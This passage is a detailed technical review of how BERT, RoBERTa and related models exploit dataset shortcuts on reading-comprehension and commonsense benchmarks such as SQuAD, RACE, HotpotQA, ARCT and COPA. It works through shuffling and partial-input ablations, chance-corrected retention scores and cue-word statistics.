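BERT's score drops little when the sentences are put in the wrong order, and on SQuAD 1.1 it drops by almost nothing. The SQuAD result doesn't necessarily point to a shortcut, because the answer to most SQuAD questions lies in one sentence, where a careful human reader would also find it. Shuffling the words within sentences gives stronger evidence of a shortcut, since BERT keeps 78.5% of its score on average even though the sentences have lost most of their grammar. These percentages compare total scores before and after shuffling. They don't show what share of the originally correct answers stayed correct, because BERT may also get some questions right after shuffling that it got wrong before.

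Deleting pronouns, logical words or causal words lowers BERT's score by about 1% or less on average, but these three deletions are weak tests of whether the questions require reasoning. A SQuAD 1.1 passage has about 148 tokens and loses only 1.4 causal words on average, and a third of the questions have passages with no causal words. Removing a "because" from a sentence unrelated to the answer doesn't make the question harder.

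To check whether people could solve the damaged questions, Sugawara and colleagues took 20 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 20 from RACE, all of which BERT had answered correctly on the original text, and judged whether the damaged passage still gave reasonable grounds for the answer. With only the content words left, it did for all 20 SQuAD questions and 19 of the RACE questions. The annotators could guess the missing function words for many of the SQuAD questions, but they judged that none of those words were necessary. These questions are easy, so BERT's success on them is not evidence of a shortcut.

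The result was different for the shuffled RACE passages, where people could solve 6 of the 20 questions and BERT solved 15. If BERT had solved the same six and guessed the other fourteen, it would have got nine or ten right. In one passage, a teacher named Chris Ulmer calls up his pupils individually to compliment them. The shuffled version keeps the names and a few revealing words, but nobody could tell from it who does what to whom. BERT still picks the option that he praises his students one by one. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that BERT exploits patterns in the options and in their relation to the passage. Twenty questions are too few to measure how common this is.

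### Allowing for guesses

BERT keeps 75% of its RACE accuracy when all the passage words are shuffled. It would keep 36% by picking options at random, because RACE has four options and 25 is 36% of 68.8. Percentages of the original score therefore flatter a model on multiple-choice questions. A fairer measure is the share of above-chance performance that the model retains:

R = 100 × (perturbed − chance) / (clean − chance)

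R is 100% if the perturbation leaves accuracy unchanged, 0% if accuracy falls to chance, and negative if it falls below chance. Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)c, where c is the chance score, so k = (accuracy − c)/(1 − c). R is the ratio of k after the perturbation to k before it, since the factor 1 − c cancels. For shuffled RACE passages, R is (51.7 − 25)/(68.8 − 25), or 61%.

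This correction narrows the gap between the two kinds of dataset. When all the passage words are shuffled, BERT keeps an average of 44.4% of its score on the five extractive datasets and 78.7% on the five multiple-choice ones. The multiple-choice average falls to 63% if chance is taken as 50% for MultiRC, where BERT judged each option true or false, and 25% for the other four.

The chance score is close to zero on every extractive dataset except SQuAD 2.0, where half of the questions have no answer and a model that always abstains scores 50.1. BERT's total on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 81.9 to 52.4, a loss of about a third, but R is only 7% when measured from that baseline. F1 on the answerable questions fell from 82.6 to 9.1, while the score on the unanswerable ones rose from 79.9 to 95.5, because BERT had mostly stopped answering. Correcting SQuAD 2.0 lowers the extractive average from 44% to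 33%, which is still below the 63% for multiple choice.

How much of the score survives shuffling presumably depends partly on the task. A model that has to mark the exact words of an answer must locate them in the passage, and shuffling separates them from the nearby words that would identify them. In a multiple-choice question, the answer is already written out, and the model only has to choose the option that best fits the words in the passage.

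### Shuffled sentences, shortened questions and "wasn't"

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, ran related tests on BERT-base with five extractive datasets, all containing unanswerable questions. One, Natural Questions, consists of real Google searches. The models in the table were trained normally, and only the test questions changed. All scores are F1.

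| | Original | Sentences shuffled | First half of question | First word of question | No question | Filler word added | Question negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 69.5 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 38.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 42.0 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 67.6 | 68.9 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 32.4 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 31.2 | 16.1 |
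| NewsQA | 60.1 | 48.2 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 |

Shuffling sentences lowers scores most on TriviaQA and NewsQA, where passages average more than 700 words. Sen and Saffari attribute this to length. In their experiments, BERT-base processed at most 384 tokens at a time, so shuffling a long article may also move two related sentences into different windows, where they are never processed together. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that BERT relied on the article's structure.

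On SQuAD 2.0, BERT scores higher with no question than with the first half of one. Sen and Saffari point out that its score without a question, 49.5, is 65% of the original and comes mostly from unanswerable questions. A model that abstained every time would score slightly higher, and in Sugawara and colleagues' version of this test, BERT did abstain every time. The score is therefore no evidence that BERT can work out an answer without seeing the question.

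On Natural Questions, BERT keeps 68% of its F1 when given only the first word of the question, such as "who" or "when". Sen and Saffari compared this with a simple rule that returns the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and so on. The rule scored 35.9, though some of its points may come from unanswerable questions whose passages contain nothing of the right type. Still, BERT can evidently get much of its score from just the type of answer and a short passage to search.

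For the filler test, Sen and Saffari put "really", "definitely" or "actually" before the main verb of each question. F1 fell modestly, by 2 to 6 points. This test measures oversensitivity more cleanly than the automatic paraphrases did, because the same models answered each question with and without the added word, which hardly changes the question's meaning.

Negation, by contrast, should change the answer. Sen and Saffari turned "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader" and kept the old answer as the reference, so a good reader should score close to zero. On Natural Questions, the model scored 68.9, nearly the same as without the negation. Only the SQuAD 2.0 model scored close to zero, probably because 85% of the questions containing "n't" in its training data are unanswerable, so a model can learn to abstain whenever "n't" appears. Without the other four datasets for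 comparison, its low score would have looked like an understanding of negation.

Shuffling the words of the question instead of the passage gives similar results. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) did this for QNLI, a task derived from SQuAD in which the model decides whether a text contains the answer to a question. They took questions that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had got right, and found that 89.4% of the decisions were still correct after shuffling. With two equally common labels, chance is 50%, so R is about 79%. One question asks how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. When Pham and colleagues swapped two nouns to ask how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions, RoBERTa still judged, with 99% confidence, that the text contained the answer.

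Pham and colleagues also tried to make RoBERTa more sensitive to word order. Before the normal fine-tuning, they trained it to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped. Shuffling words then removed 35% of its above-chance performance on QNLI, up from 18%. But the extra training raised average F1 on SQuAD 2.0 by only 0.13 points. Greater sensitivity to word order mostly doesn't improve a model's ordinary test score.

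### Training on damaged text

Sugawara and colleagues repeated three ablations with the training passages altered in the same way as the test passages, to find out how much of the loss came from the model's unfamiliarity with such text. On SQuAD 1.1, F1 rose from 35.9 to 68.0 for fully shuffled passages and from 62.1 to 82.4 for words shuffled within sentences. Across the ten datasets, BERT kept 80.1% of its original score on fully shuffled passages and 91.8% with words shuffled within sentences, up from 61.6% and 78.5%. Much of the loss when only the test passages were altered therefore came from unfamiliarity.

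Two of the retrained scores are suspiciously high. On HotpotQA, BERT did better with the words of each sentence shuffled (66.8) than with the original text (63.6). On SQuAD 2.0, it recognised 97.1% of the unanswerable questions in fully shuffled text, up from 79.9% in readable text, while still scoring 63.6 on the answerable ones. The shuffling method may explain these results. It moves text in pieces as long as the answer, so a model trained on them could learn where an answer may start and end. An unanswerable question has no answer to set the length of the pieces, and the model might recognise it from that difference alone. If so, the extractive scores in this design overstate how well a model can answer from the words alone.

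The part-of-speech codes are also part of this design, and they produced the most striking result for SQuAD 1.1. Each word in the passage and question becomes a code such as noun7 or verb4. A word keeps its code within one passage but gets a new one in the next, so the codes have no lasting meaning. The question "To whom did the Virgin Mary allegedly appear in 1858 in Lourdes France?" becomes a sequence containing noun7, noun8 and verb4. In the passage, the same codes appear just before noun27, noun28 and noun29. BERT returns those three codes, which stand for "Saint Bernadette Soubirous".

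With a vocabulary of 248 codes, BERT reaches an F1 of 61.2 on SQuAD, two thirds of its usual score. The codes hide what the words mean but preserve their order, their grammatical class and, above all, which words of the question recur in the passage, and this is enough to answer many of the questions. It isn't enough on RACE, MCTest and SWAG (a dataset about what happens next in a described scene), where BERT scores 25 or 26%, which is chance. The right option in those datasets often uses different words from the passage, and the codes don't show that "big" and "large" have similar meanings. Long passages also make matching harder. On HotpotQA, BERT scores 16.8 with coded text, but 56.4 when the irrelevant paragraphs are removed.

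Si and colleagues, whose gibberish attacks on BERT appear in the previous section, damaged the training questions and left the test questions intact. A model trained this way has never seen a passage from which it could learn to read for answers, but it gets the whole passage during the test.

| | Chance | Normal training | Trained on shuffled passages | R | Trained without passages | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
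| RACE-H (high school) | 25 | 64.7 | 56.6 | 80 | 51.5 | 67 |
| RACE-M (middle school) | 25 | 75.6 | 63.2 | 75 | 48.1 | 46 |
| MC500 (larger part of MCTest) | 25 | 69.3 | 50.8 | 58 | 38.7 | 31 |
| MCScript | 50 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 97 | 76.8 | 71 |
| DREAM | 33.3 | 62.8 | 46.8 | 46 | 41.9 | 29 |

For RACE-H with shuffled passages, R is (56.6 − 25)/(64.7 − 25) = 31.6/39.7, or about 80%. Without passages, it is 26.5/39.7, or about 67%. Sampling error on the 3,498 test questions makes these figures uncertain by no more than two or three points. So BERT can acquire most of its above-chance performance on high-school reading questions from training examples whose passages are shuffled or missing.

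The low scores in this experiment are less reliable than the high ones. On DREAM, BERT scored 62.2 when the training questions were missing but 50.5 when they were shuffled. A shuffled question can't contain less information than no question, so training must sometimes have gone badly. Sugawara and colleagues had the same trouble with RACE, where two of their retrained models failed to converge.

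Sen and Saffari also corrupted only the training data, by giving answerable questions random wrong answers from the same passage. With 90% of the answers wrong, BERT-base still scored 32.1 on SQuAD's answerable questions, down from 78.5. They conclude that some questions must be trivial. But a model that had learned to read from the correct examples would be just as resilient, because the remaining 10% still amounts to several thousand examples and the random wrong answers don't push the model in any consistent direction.

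### With the passage or the question gone

BERT received the passages at test time, so the 67% for RACE-H is not the share of its above-chance score that it could get without reading them. *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) reports a true partial-input baseline, with RoBERTa-large trained and tested on RACE without the passages. It scored 47.3% on the high-school part, compared with 81.3% for a version trained and tested with them, which makes R 40%.

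R is 67% for BERT and 40% for RoBERTa mostly because RoBERTa scores far higher with the full text, which raises the denominator. When trained without passages, the two models score similarly, 51.5 for BERT and 47.3 for RoBERTa. Measured against BERT's full-text score of 64.7, RoBERTa's 47.3 would give an R of 56%. R falls as the full model improves, even if the questions stay just as guessable, so R values for different models aren't interchangeable. When Sugawara and colleagues removed the passage only at test time, BERT-large's score on the whole of RACE dropped from 68.8 to 41.0, an R of 37%.

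Such baselines for reading comprehension are older than these models. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) complained that papers introducing a dataset often didn't report how well a model does without the question or without the passage. They reported these results for five datasets, using strong models from before BERT. To remove the information in the questions, they paired each passage with a random question. To remove the information in the passages, they replaced each passage with gibberish that contained the candidate answers in random places.

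On some datasets, models kept much of their score, or even improved, when part of the input was removed. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads twenty sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next. When the word was a verb, one model scored 52.5% with the story and 55.7% without it. In Who-did-What, where the task is to supply a person's name missing from a news sentence, a model given only the accompanying article scored 52.2%, compared with 67.0% for one given both the article and the sentence. On one of the artificial tasks in a collection called bAbI, a model given only the passage scored 60%, compared with 39% for one given both the passage and the question.

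SQuAD did well on this test. F1 fell from 79.1 to 4.0 without the passage and to 14.8 without the question, and Kaushik and Lipton called the dataset unusually carefully designed. The coded-text result shows that this was too generous, because a partial-input baseline can only detect cues that sit in one part of the input. Matching the question's words against the passage takes both parts, so a dataset can pass this test and still let a matching rule score 61.2 F1. SQuAD's format also helps it here, since a model that must mark a span has little to go on when the passage is gibberish.

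RACE has the opposite weakness. In Berzak and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa scored 47.1% on all of RACE without the passage and 40.0% when it saw only the four options. Flaws in the dataset may not explain all of this. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) points out that world knowledge can be enough to deduce an answer without reading the text. On SWAG, Sugawara and colleagues found that BERT scores 74.9% without the opening sentence and 85.4% with it. They suspect that data leakage gives BERT an unfair advantage, because its pre-training included the same books used to train the language model that wrote SWAG's wrong options.

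Human scores help test the world-knowledge explanation. Berzak and colleagues had crowdworkers answer the RACE questions without the passage, paying a bonus for each correct guess, and the crowdworkers got about 39% right. Others who had the passage scored 74.8%, so R for people is about 29%, compared with 38% for RoBERTa on the whole of RACE. People as well as models can therefore guess some exam answers from the options, so beating chance is too low a bar for judging a model.

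But the model and the crowdworkers don't tend to guess the same questions correctly. Both were right on 18% of them, close to the 18.5% (47.1% of 39.3%) expected if their successes were unrelated. The same holds for OneStopQA, a set of questions on newspaper articles that Berzak and colleagues wrote to be hard to guess. Without the passage, RoBERTa got 37.2% right and people got about 32% right. Both were right on 12%, which is the overlap expected by chance. If RoBERTa were using the same general knowledge as people, the two should agree more often. It's more likely that RoBERTa learned regularities in the wording of RACE's questions and options during training, which people couldn't learn from seeing a handful of questions.

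## Which shortcuts do the datasets offer, and can they account for a near-human score?

Ablations show that a model can answer many questions without the information a reader would need, but they don't identify the rule it follows instead. To explain a high score by shortcuts, researchers have to name a rule, count the questions it applies to and measure its accuracy on them. Suppose a rule applies to two thirds of a dataset's two-choice questions and is right on 60% of those. That is a flaw in the dataset, but following the rule and guessing on the remaining questions would score only about 57%, so the rule could not explain a model's score of 77%.

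*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) sorts the known shortcuts into four types: text overlap, answer type, answer position, and statistical bias, such as a word that appears more often in right options than in wrong ones.

### Repeated words, answer types and positions

A SQuAD question usually repeats words from the sentence that answers it. Crowdworkers had a few minutes to write with the paragraph in front of them, and the quickest way to produce a question is to rearrange a sentence. "What causes precipitation to fall?" keeps two of the passage's words almost unchanged. BERT's F1 of 61.2 on passages written in codes shows how well a model can score by using repeated words. Distractor sentences work because they also repeat the question's words. In another experiment described in the survey, Gan and Ng (2019) reworded SQuAD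 questions using words that appear near a wrong answer in the passage. The models' scores dropped, as one would expect if they were selecting the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question.

People who type a question into Google have not seen the passage that will answer it, so questions in Natural Questions should share fewer words with their passages. But a model can still use the type of answer a question calls for. If a passage contains only one date, the model can answer a "when" question by picking that date, without using the rest of the question. This shortcut probably explains why BERT kept 68% of its F1 on Natural Questions with only the first word of each question.

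The evidence on position is thinner. According to the survey, Ko and colleagues (2020) trained models only on SQuAD questions whose answer lies in the first sentence of the passage, and the models did much worse on SQuAD's ordinary development questions. The survey counts this as evidence of position bias in SQuAD, but Ko and colleagues created the bias by selecting the training questions. Their experiment shows that models will rely on position when it works, but it doesn't measure how well position works in the full dataset.

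*Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco, Branco and colleagues, 2021) measures how useful answer position is as a shortcut in several multiple-choice datasets. In ARC, a set of school science questions with four options, the right answer comes first in 21.4% of the training questions and in each other position in about 26%. Always choosing the most common position would gain 1.5 percentage points over random guessing. In CommonsenseQA, whose five-option questions test everyday knowledge, the gain would be less than half a point.

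The length of an option can also be a cue. *Doing Good or Doing Right?* (2021) lists sentence length among the spurious correlations found in inference tasks, where a model judges how one sentence relates to another. In exam questions, the right option could similarly tend to be longer if writers add detail to make it indisputably correct.

### Two-paragraph questions with one-paragraph answers

HotpotQA's questions are meant to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain nature reserve protects. The paragraph about the reserve names the animal, the bonobo, and another paragraph gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But a reader can skip the paragraph about the reserve, because only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question is about an animal.

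To find out how often this happens, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that cannot combine paragraphs, which is the ability being tested. BERT processes the question with each paragraph separately and produces an answer each time, along with a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The model takes its final answer from the paragraph where that score is lowest. It reached an F1 of 67.1 on the validation questions, less than three points below the 69.8 that the best system on the public leaderboard reached on the hidden test set.

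People can use the same shortcut. Graduate students in language processing answered 200 "bridge" questions, in which a shared name links the two paragraphs supposedly needed for the answer. They scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when Min and colleagues withheld one of those two. So the high score of single-paragraph BERT reflects a flaw in the questions and is not evidence that BERT handles them worse than people do.

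Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions by hand and found that 27 needed both paragraphs. In another 35, the eight irrelevant paragraphs offered no plausible alternative to the right one, usually because they contained nothing of the right type. In 26, part of the question was redundant. One of these asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures, but the company had only one founder, so the description of him is unnecessary. Eight asked for only a single fact, and four had wrong or ambiguous answers.

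The competitors are weak because HotpotQA's makers chose the irrelevant paragraphs with TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives more weight to rare words. It finds paragraphs that share vocabulary with the question, but a question about an animal may still come without a second animal. Min and colleagues cut each question down to five tokens, starting at its question word, which is often enough to tell what type of thing to look for. Single-paragraph BERT still scored 52.1.

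Stronger replacements for the weak paragraphs were hard to find. For each question, Min and colleagues took the 50 paragraphs with the highest TF-IDF similarity and kept the eight that single-paragraph BERT rated most likely to contain an answer. The model's F1 fell to 46.8, but recovered to 60.1 after training on paragraphs chosen in the same way. When the choice was limited to paragraphs about the right type of entity, F1 was 40.7 before retraining and 58.4 after. Some of this recovery is unsurprising, because about a third of the bridge questions are redundant or single-fact questions, which need only one paragraph whatever the others contain.

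HotpotQA also has comparison questions, and the shortcut doesn't work on many of them. A model needs both birth dates to say whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. Questions like this make up 45% of the comparisons, and single-paragraph BERT scored 54.5 on them, close to chance.

None of this proves that models given all ten paragraphs ignore the link between them. Tang and colleagues (2021), as summarised in the survey, provide more direct evidence. They split bridge questions into their component questions and found that models often got the full question right but a component wrong. A model that had worked through both steps should rarely do that.

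### Cues in the answer options

Multiple-choice datasets have another source of cues, because someone has to produce the wrong options. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers make and use datasets, traces many such flaws to assumptions in task design and to instructions that leave too much to the people writing the examples.

Commonsense Explanation gives a false statement, such as "He drinks apple", and asks which of three sentences explains why it makes no sense. The right answer is "Apple can not be drunk", and one of the wrong ones is about the taste of apple juice. An explanation of why something is impossible will naturally contain a negation. In *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021) found that "not" was the word that best predicted the right option. RoBERTa-large scored 85.4% when given the three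 options but not the false statement.

Questions also reflect the habits of the individual annotators who wrote them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), as summarised by Branco and colleagues, found that models didn't generalise well from questions by some annotators to questions by others. Learning these habits raises a model's score when the same people wrote the training and test questions.

The table compares scores from the options alone with scores from the full question. As in the previous section, R is the share of above-chance performance that remains with the options alone. ARCT, a test of argument comprehension, and COPA, a test of causal judgement, are discussed further below. PIQA asks which of two methods achieves a practical goal.

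| | Model | Chance | Options only | Full question | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense Explanation | RoBERTa-large | 33.3 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 86 |
| PIQA | RoBERTa-large | 50 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 80 |
| ARCT, original version | BERT-large, best runs | 50 | 71.2 | 77.0 | 79 |
| COPA | RoBERTa-large | 50 | 59.6 | 87.7 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA | RoBERTa-large | 20 | 21.8 | 73.8 | 3 |
| ARC | RoBERTa-large | 25 | 24.5 | 43.5 | −3 |

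Datasets can therefore avoid options that give away the answer. The crowdworkers for CommonsenseQA wrote questions around links between everyday concepts, taken from a database called ConceptNet, so they may have had fewer wrong options to invent.

A model can score well from the options alone without having learned a quirk of the dataset. Branco and colleagues argue that without the goal, both PIQA solutions should be equally likely, because the wrong one isn't always blatant nonsense. But general knowledge can raise the score even if it helps on only some questions. For example, one PIQA question asks how to make a bulletin board and offers a choice between gluing wine corks and gluing wine bottles into a picture frame. The corks are more plausible for almost any goal. Without a human score on the solutions alone, the 73.5% could come from general knowledge as well as from patterns in the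 wording.

Branco and colleagues searched PIQA for such patterns and found no single word or word pair that came close to explaining the score. Memorised text is also unlikely to explain it. About 13% of the questions share word sequences with the text the team checked, which was mostly pre-training collections. RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the remaining questions, almost the same as on the whole set.

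### How much is the word "not" worth?

The best-known attempt to attribute a near-human score to word cues involves ARCT, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are assumptions that connect the reason to a conclusion. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google". The wrong one, "All other search engines redirect to Google", would support the opposite claim. Benjamin Heinzerling points out that even this example depends on an odd use of "redirect" (*NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, The Gradient, 2019).

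Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT-large on the task's 1,210 training items. The best run scored 77.0%, compared with 79.8% for people without training in the task. They doubted that BERT had the knowledge the task requires and looked for words that predict the correct answer.

They define three quantities for a cue word k. Let n be the number of items, T(i, j) the set of words in warrant j of item i, where j is 0 or 1, and yᵢ the index of the correct warrant in item i. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

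Applicability is the number of items in which the word occurs in only one of the warrants:

αₖ = Σᵢ 1[k ∈ T(i, j) and k ∉ T(i, 1 − j) for some j]

Productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is the right one:

πₖ = (1/αₖ) Σᵢ 1[k ∈ T(i, yᵢ) and k ∉ T(i, 1 − yᵢ)]

Coverage is the share of all items to which the cue applies:

ξₖ = αₖ / n

The word "not" has the strongest signal. Across the whole dataset, it occurs in only one of the two warrants in 64% of the items (its coverage), and that warrant is right in 61% of those items (its productivity). The design of the task makes such an imbalance likely, because the two warrants must lead to opposite conclusions and the easiest way to reverse a sentence is to add or remove a "not".

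A simple rule would be to choose the warrant with "not" where the cue applies and toss a coin elsewhere. With m options, its expected accuracy is

1/m + ξₖ(πₖ − 1/m)

For "not", this accuracy is 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.11, or 57%. On the test items alone, where coverage is 0.77 but productivity is only 0.52, it is 51.5%. The strongest single cue therefore barely beats chance on the questions where BERT scored 77%.

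Niven and Kao describe "not" as one cue among many, including "is", "do", "are" and pairs such as "will not". Their simplest model, which represents a warrant by its word vectors and ignores word order, scored 60.6% in its best run on the warrants alone. This suggests how much single words can contribute. BERT's best run on the same input scored 71.2%, and the extra ten points must come from combinations of words or from knowledge that BERT gained in pre-training. For example, a person who saw only the two warrants might choose the one stating that other search engines don't redirect to Google, because it is true. Niven and Kao report no human score on the warrants alone.

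### Do cues explain all of BERT's score on ARCT?

Niven and Kao conclude that statistical cues account for BERT's entire score, partly by adding up results from its best runs. BERT reaches 71.2% from the warrants alone. Adding the reason raises the best score by 3.8 points, and adding the claim instead raises it by 2.0, for a total of exactly 77.0. The other columns of their results show how much this total depends on using the best runs.

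| Input to BERT-large | Best run | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0 | 71.2 | 67.1 |
| Warrants only | 71.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0 | 57.4 | 60.0 |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2 | 50.3 | 53.2 |

Adding the reason to the warrants lowers the median score by 10.1 points, and adding the claim lowers it by 17.2. Adding the two drops together would predict a median of about 40% for the full input, but it is 71.2%. Extra information can't make the task harder for a model that trains properly, so the low medians probably come from failed training. With the claim and warrants, half of the runs scored about 50% or less. On the full input, 5 of the 20 runs failed to train.

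Even without this problem, adding the two gains together would prove little. Both could come from the same questions, which would then be counted twice. The gain from including the reason also might not come from a cue, because a model could improve by guessing sensibly what the reason supports.

BERT's best run scored three points below the human baseline, but its typical score is eight or nine points below. The 15 runs that did train had a mean of 71.6% and a standard deviation of about 4 points. If their scores varied at random with that spread, the best of 15 would reach about 78%, so the gap looks as small as three points mostly because the luckiest run was picked.

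In their other, much stronger experiment, Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the right answer switched. For example, when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant becomes the one saying that search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so a rule that looks only at the warrants makes the same choice in both copies and scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original items and tested on the balanced ones, had a median score of 50.5% across runs and a best score of 53.3%.

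A model that understood the arguments would change its choice when the claim is reversed. BERT mostly did not, so understanding the arguments can't explain its original score. Cues in the warrants may not have been the only source, however. A model that connected claims and warrants by topic but overlooked the added "not" would also score about 50%. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019) suggest this explanation in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, and it fits the experiments in which BERT gave almost the same answers to "who was" and "who wasn't".

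BERT also had no chance to learn from balanced examples, because its training items still contained the cues. Niven and Kao mention in a footnote that training on the negated data does bring scores above chance, which they attribute to patterns that link claims to warrants. One such pattern could be matching negation to negation. In the Google item, the claim with "not" goes with the warrant with "not", and the claim without it goes with the other warrant. This rule therefore gets both copies right, even though "not" in the warrants alone no longer identifies the correct one.

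Branco and colleagues later trained and tested other models on the balanced version. RoBERTa-large averaged 81.5% over five runs, and T5-large averaged 74.3%. BERT's chance-level results therefore don't mark a limit for models of this kind. RoBERTa still reached 78.5% without the reason in its input, compared with a best score of 83.1% on the full input. Without the claim, it scored exactly 50%, as the balanced design guarantees.

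Branco and colleagues take the 78.5% as a strong sign of shortcuts. It may be one, since a model can match negation to negation without seeing the reason. But a person can also often tell which warrant supports a claim without being told the reason, as in the Google item, where the claim and the two warrants are enough. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it remains uncertain whether RoBERTa learned to follow arguments or learned subtler cues than BERT did.

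### COPA, where the score survives

In COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, a model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. For example, it must decide whether a stain came out of a shirt because someone bleached the shirt or because someone patched it. The dataset has 500 training and 500 test questions. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues applied Niven and Kao's measures to the training questions and found several weak cues. The word "a" has a coverage of 21.2% and a productivity of 57.5%, so a rule based on it would score 51.6%. The word "the" is a cue for the wrong answer, since the alternative that contains it is right only 38.8% of the time.

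With so few questions, some imbalances will arise by accident, and an accidental imbalance in the training questions won't help a model on the test questions. But given only the alternatives, RoBERTa scored 59.6% on the test, about four standard errors above chance, so at least some cues must occur in both sets.

To remove them, five people wrote a new premise for every training question, so that the wrong alternative became the right one. In the new version of the shirt question, the premise is that the shirt no longer has a hole, so patching is the better answer. Crowdworkers got 97% of a sample of the new questions right, compared with 100% for the originals.

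Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues also divided the test questions into 190 "easy" ones, which the model without the premise got right in all three of its runs, and 310 "hard" ones. They also trained on half of the 1,000 questions in the balanced training set, to match the size of the original.

| Model | Training questions | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Original, 500 | 76.5 | 83.9 | 71.9 |
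| BERT-large | Balanced, 500 | 74.3 | 76.8 | 72.8 |
| BERT-large | Balanced, 1,000 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | Original, 500 | 87.7 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced, 500 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced, 1,000 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

BERT did use the cues. It scored 12 points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones when trained on the original set. Training on the full balanced set almost closed this gap, lowering its score on the easy questions and raising it on the hard ones. Its overall score dropped by only about two points, which is within the variation between runs, so cues can account for at most a small part of BERT's COPA score.

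Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues also tested BERT before any training on COPA, using its next-sentence prediction to choose the alternative that would better precede or follow the premise. BERT-base scored 66.4% and BERT-large 65.0%. These models had never seen COPA's answers, so they can't have learned which words go with them. At least 15 of the 26.5 points by which the fine-tuned model beats chance can therefore be gained without these cues.

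The table in the COPA paper suggests that RoBERTa relies a little on superficial cues, although the abstract states that it doesn't appear to. RoBERTa scores 6.3 points higher on the easy questions after normal training, and the paper's discussion acknowledges some reliance. Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues found a similar gap of 6.6 points two years later. The gap is ambiguous by itself because some of the easy questions may simply be easier. An older method that never trains on COPA's answers, and only measures how often words occur together in a large collection of text, also scores 6.3 points higher on them. The better evidence is that RoBERTa's gap closes after balanced training, while its overall score stays about the same.

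BERT kept its score on COPA but fell to chance on ARCT. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues point to the difficulty of the tasks as an explanation. Word association alone scores up to 71.4% on COPA, while ARCT needs knowledge and several steps of reasoning. The experiments also differ in design, so both results can hold for the same model. Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items and tested it on balanced ones, which shows what it had learned from flawed data. In the COPA experiment, BERT was trained on balanced questions and tested on the original ones, which shows what it can learn when the cues no longer predict the answer.

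A good score on COPA also doesn't prove that a model can reason about causes. In an example from *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, a woman banishes some children from her property, and the question asks for the cause. BERT chooses "The children hit a ball into her yard" over "The children trampled through her garden". The paper labels the ball an effect of the banishment, though many readers would accept it as a cause too. Both alternatives fit the scene, so a model that relies on association has little basis for choosing between them.

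### Do the models learn anything that transfers?

If a score came entirely from one dataset's cues, it should vanish on a dataset with different ones. Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, fine-tuned a RoBERTa-based model on each of five commonsense benchmarks and tested it on all five. Their measure is the performance loss,

PL = (accuracy after training on the same benchmark − accuracy after training on another) / accuracy after training on the same benchmark

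The model scored between 76% and 84% on the benchmark it had trained on and lost accuracy on every other one. The losses ranged from 7% on PIQA, after training on a benchmark of story explanations called aNLI, to 57% on CycIC, which asks miscellaneous questions such as what comes immediately after 2 p.m.

These two extremes partly reflect the number of answer options. On PIQA, a model that guesses still gets 50%, so the loss can't go much above 34%. CycIC usually has five options, so the loss can reach 75%. The model kept 79% of its above-chance performance in the PIQA case and 25% in the CycIC case, and all the other combinations fell in between. The losses are still large, but some of what the model learned on one benchmark clearly helped on another.

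Kejriwal and Shen think some degree of dataset bias is the most plausible explanation for the losses. They suspect a "choice bias" in aNLI and PIQA, meaning that the model prefers certain options regardless of the question, because when all four models trained on other benchmarks were wrong on these two, they always gave the same wrong answer. But aNLI and PIQA have only two options, so models that are all wrong must have chosen the same one. Branco and colleagues' test with PIQA's solutions alone is better evidence of such a bias. The losses could also arise because explaining a story and choosing a cleaning method require different knowledge.

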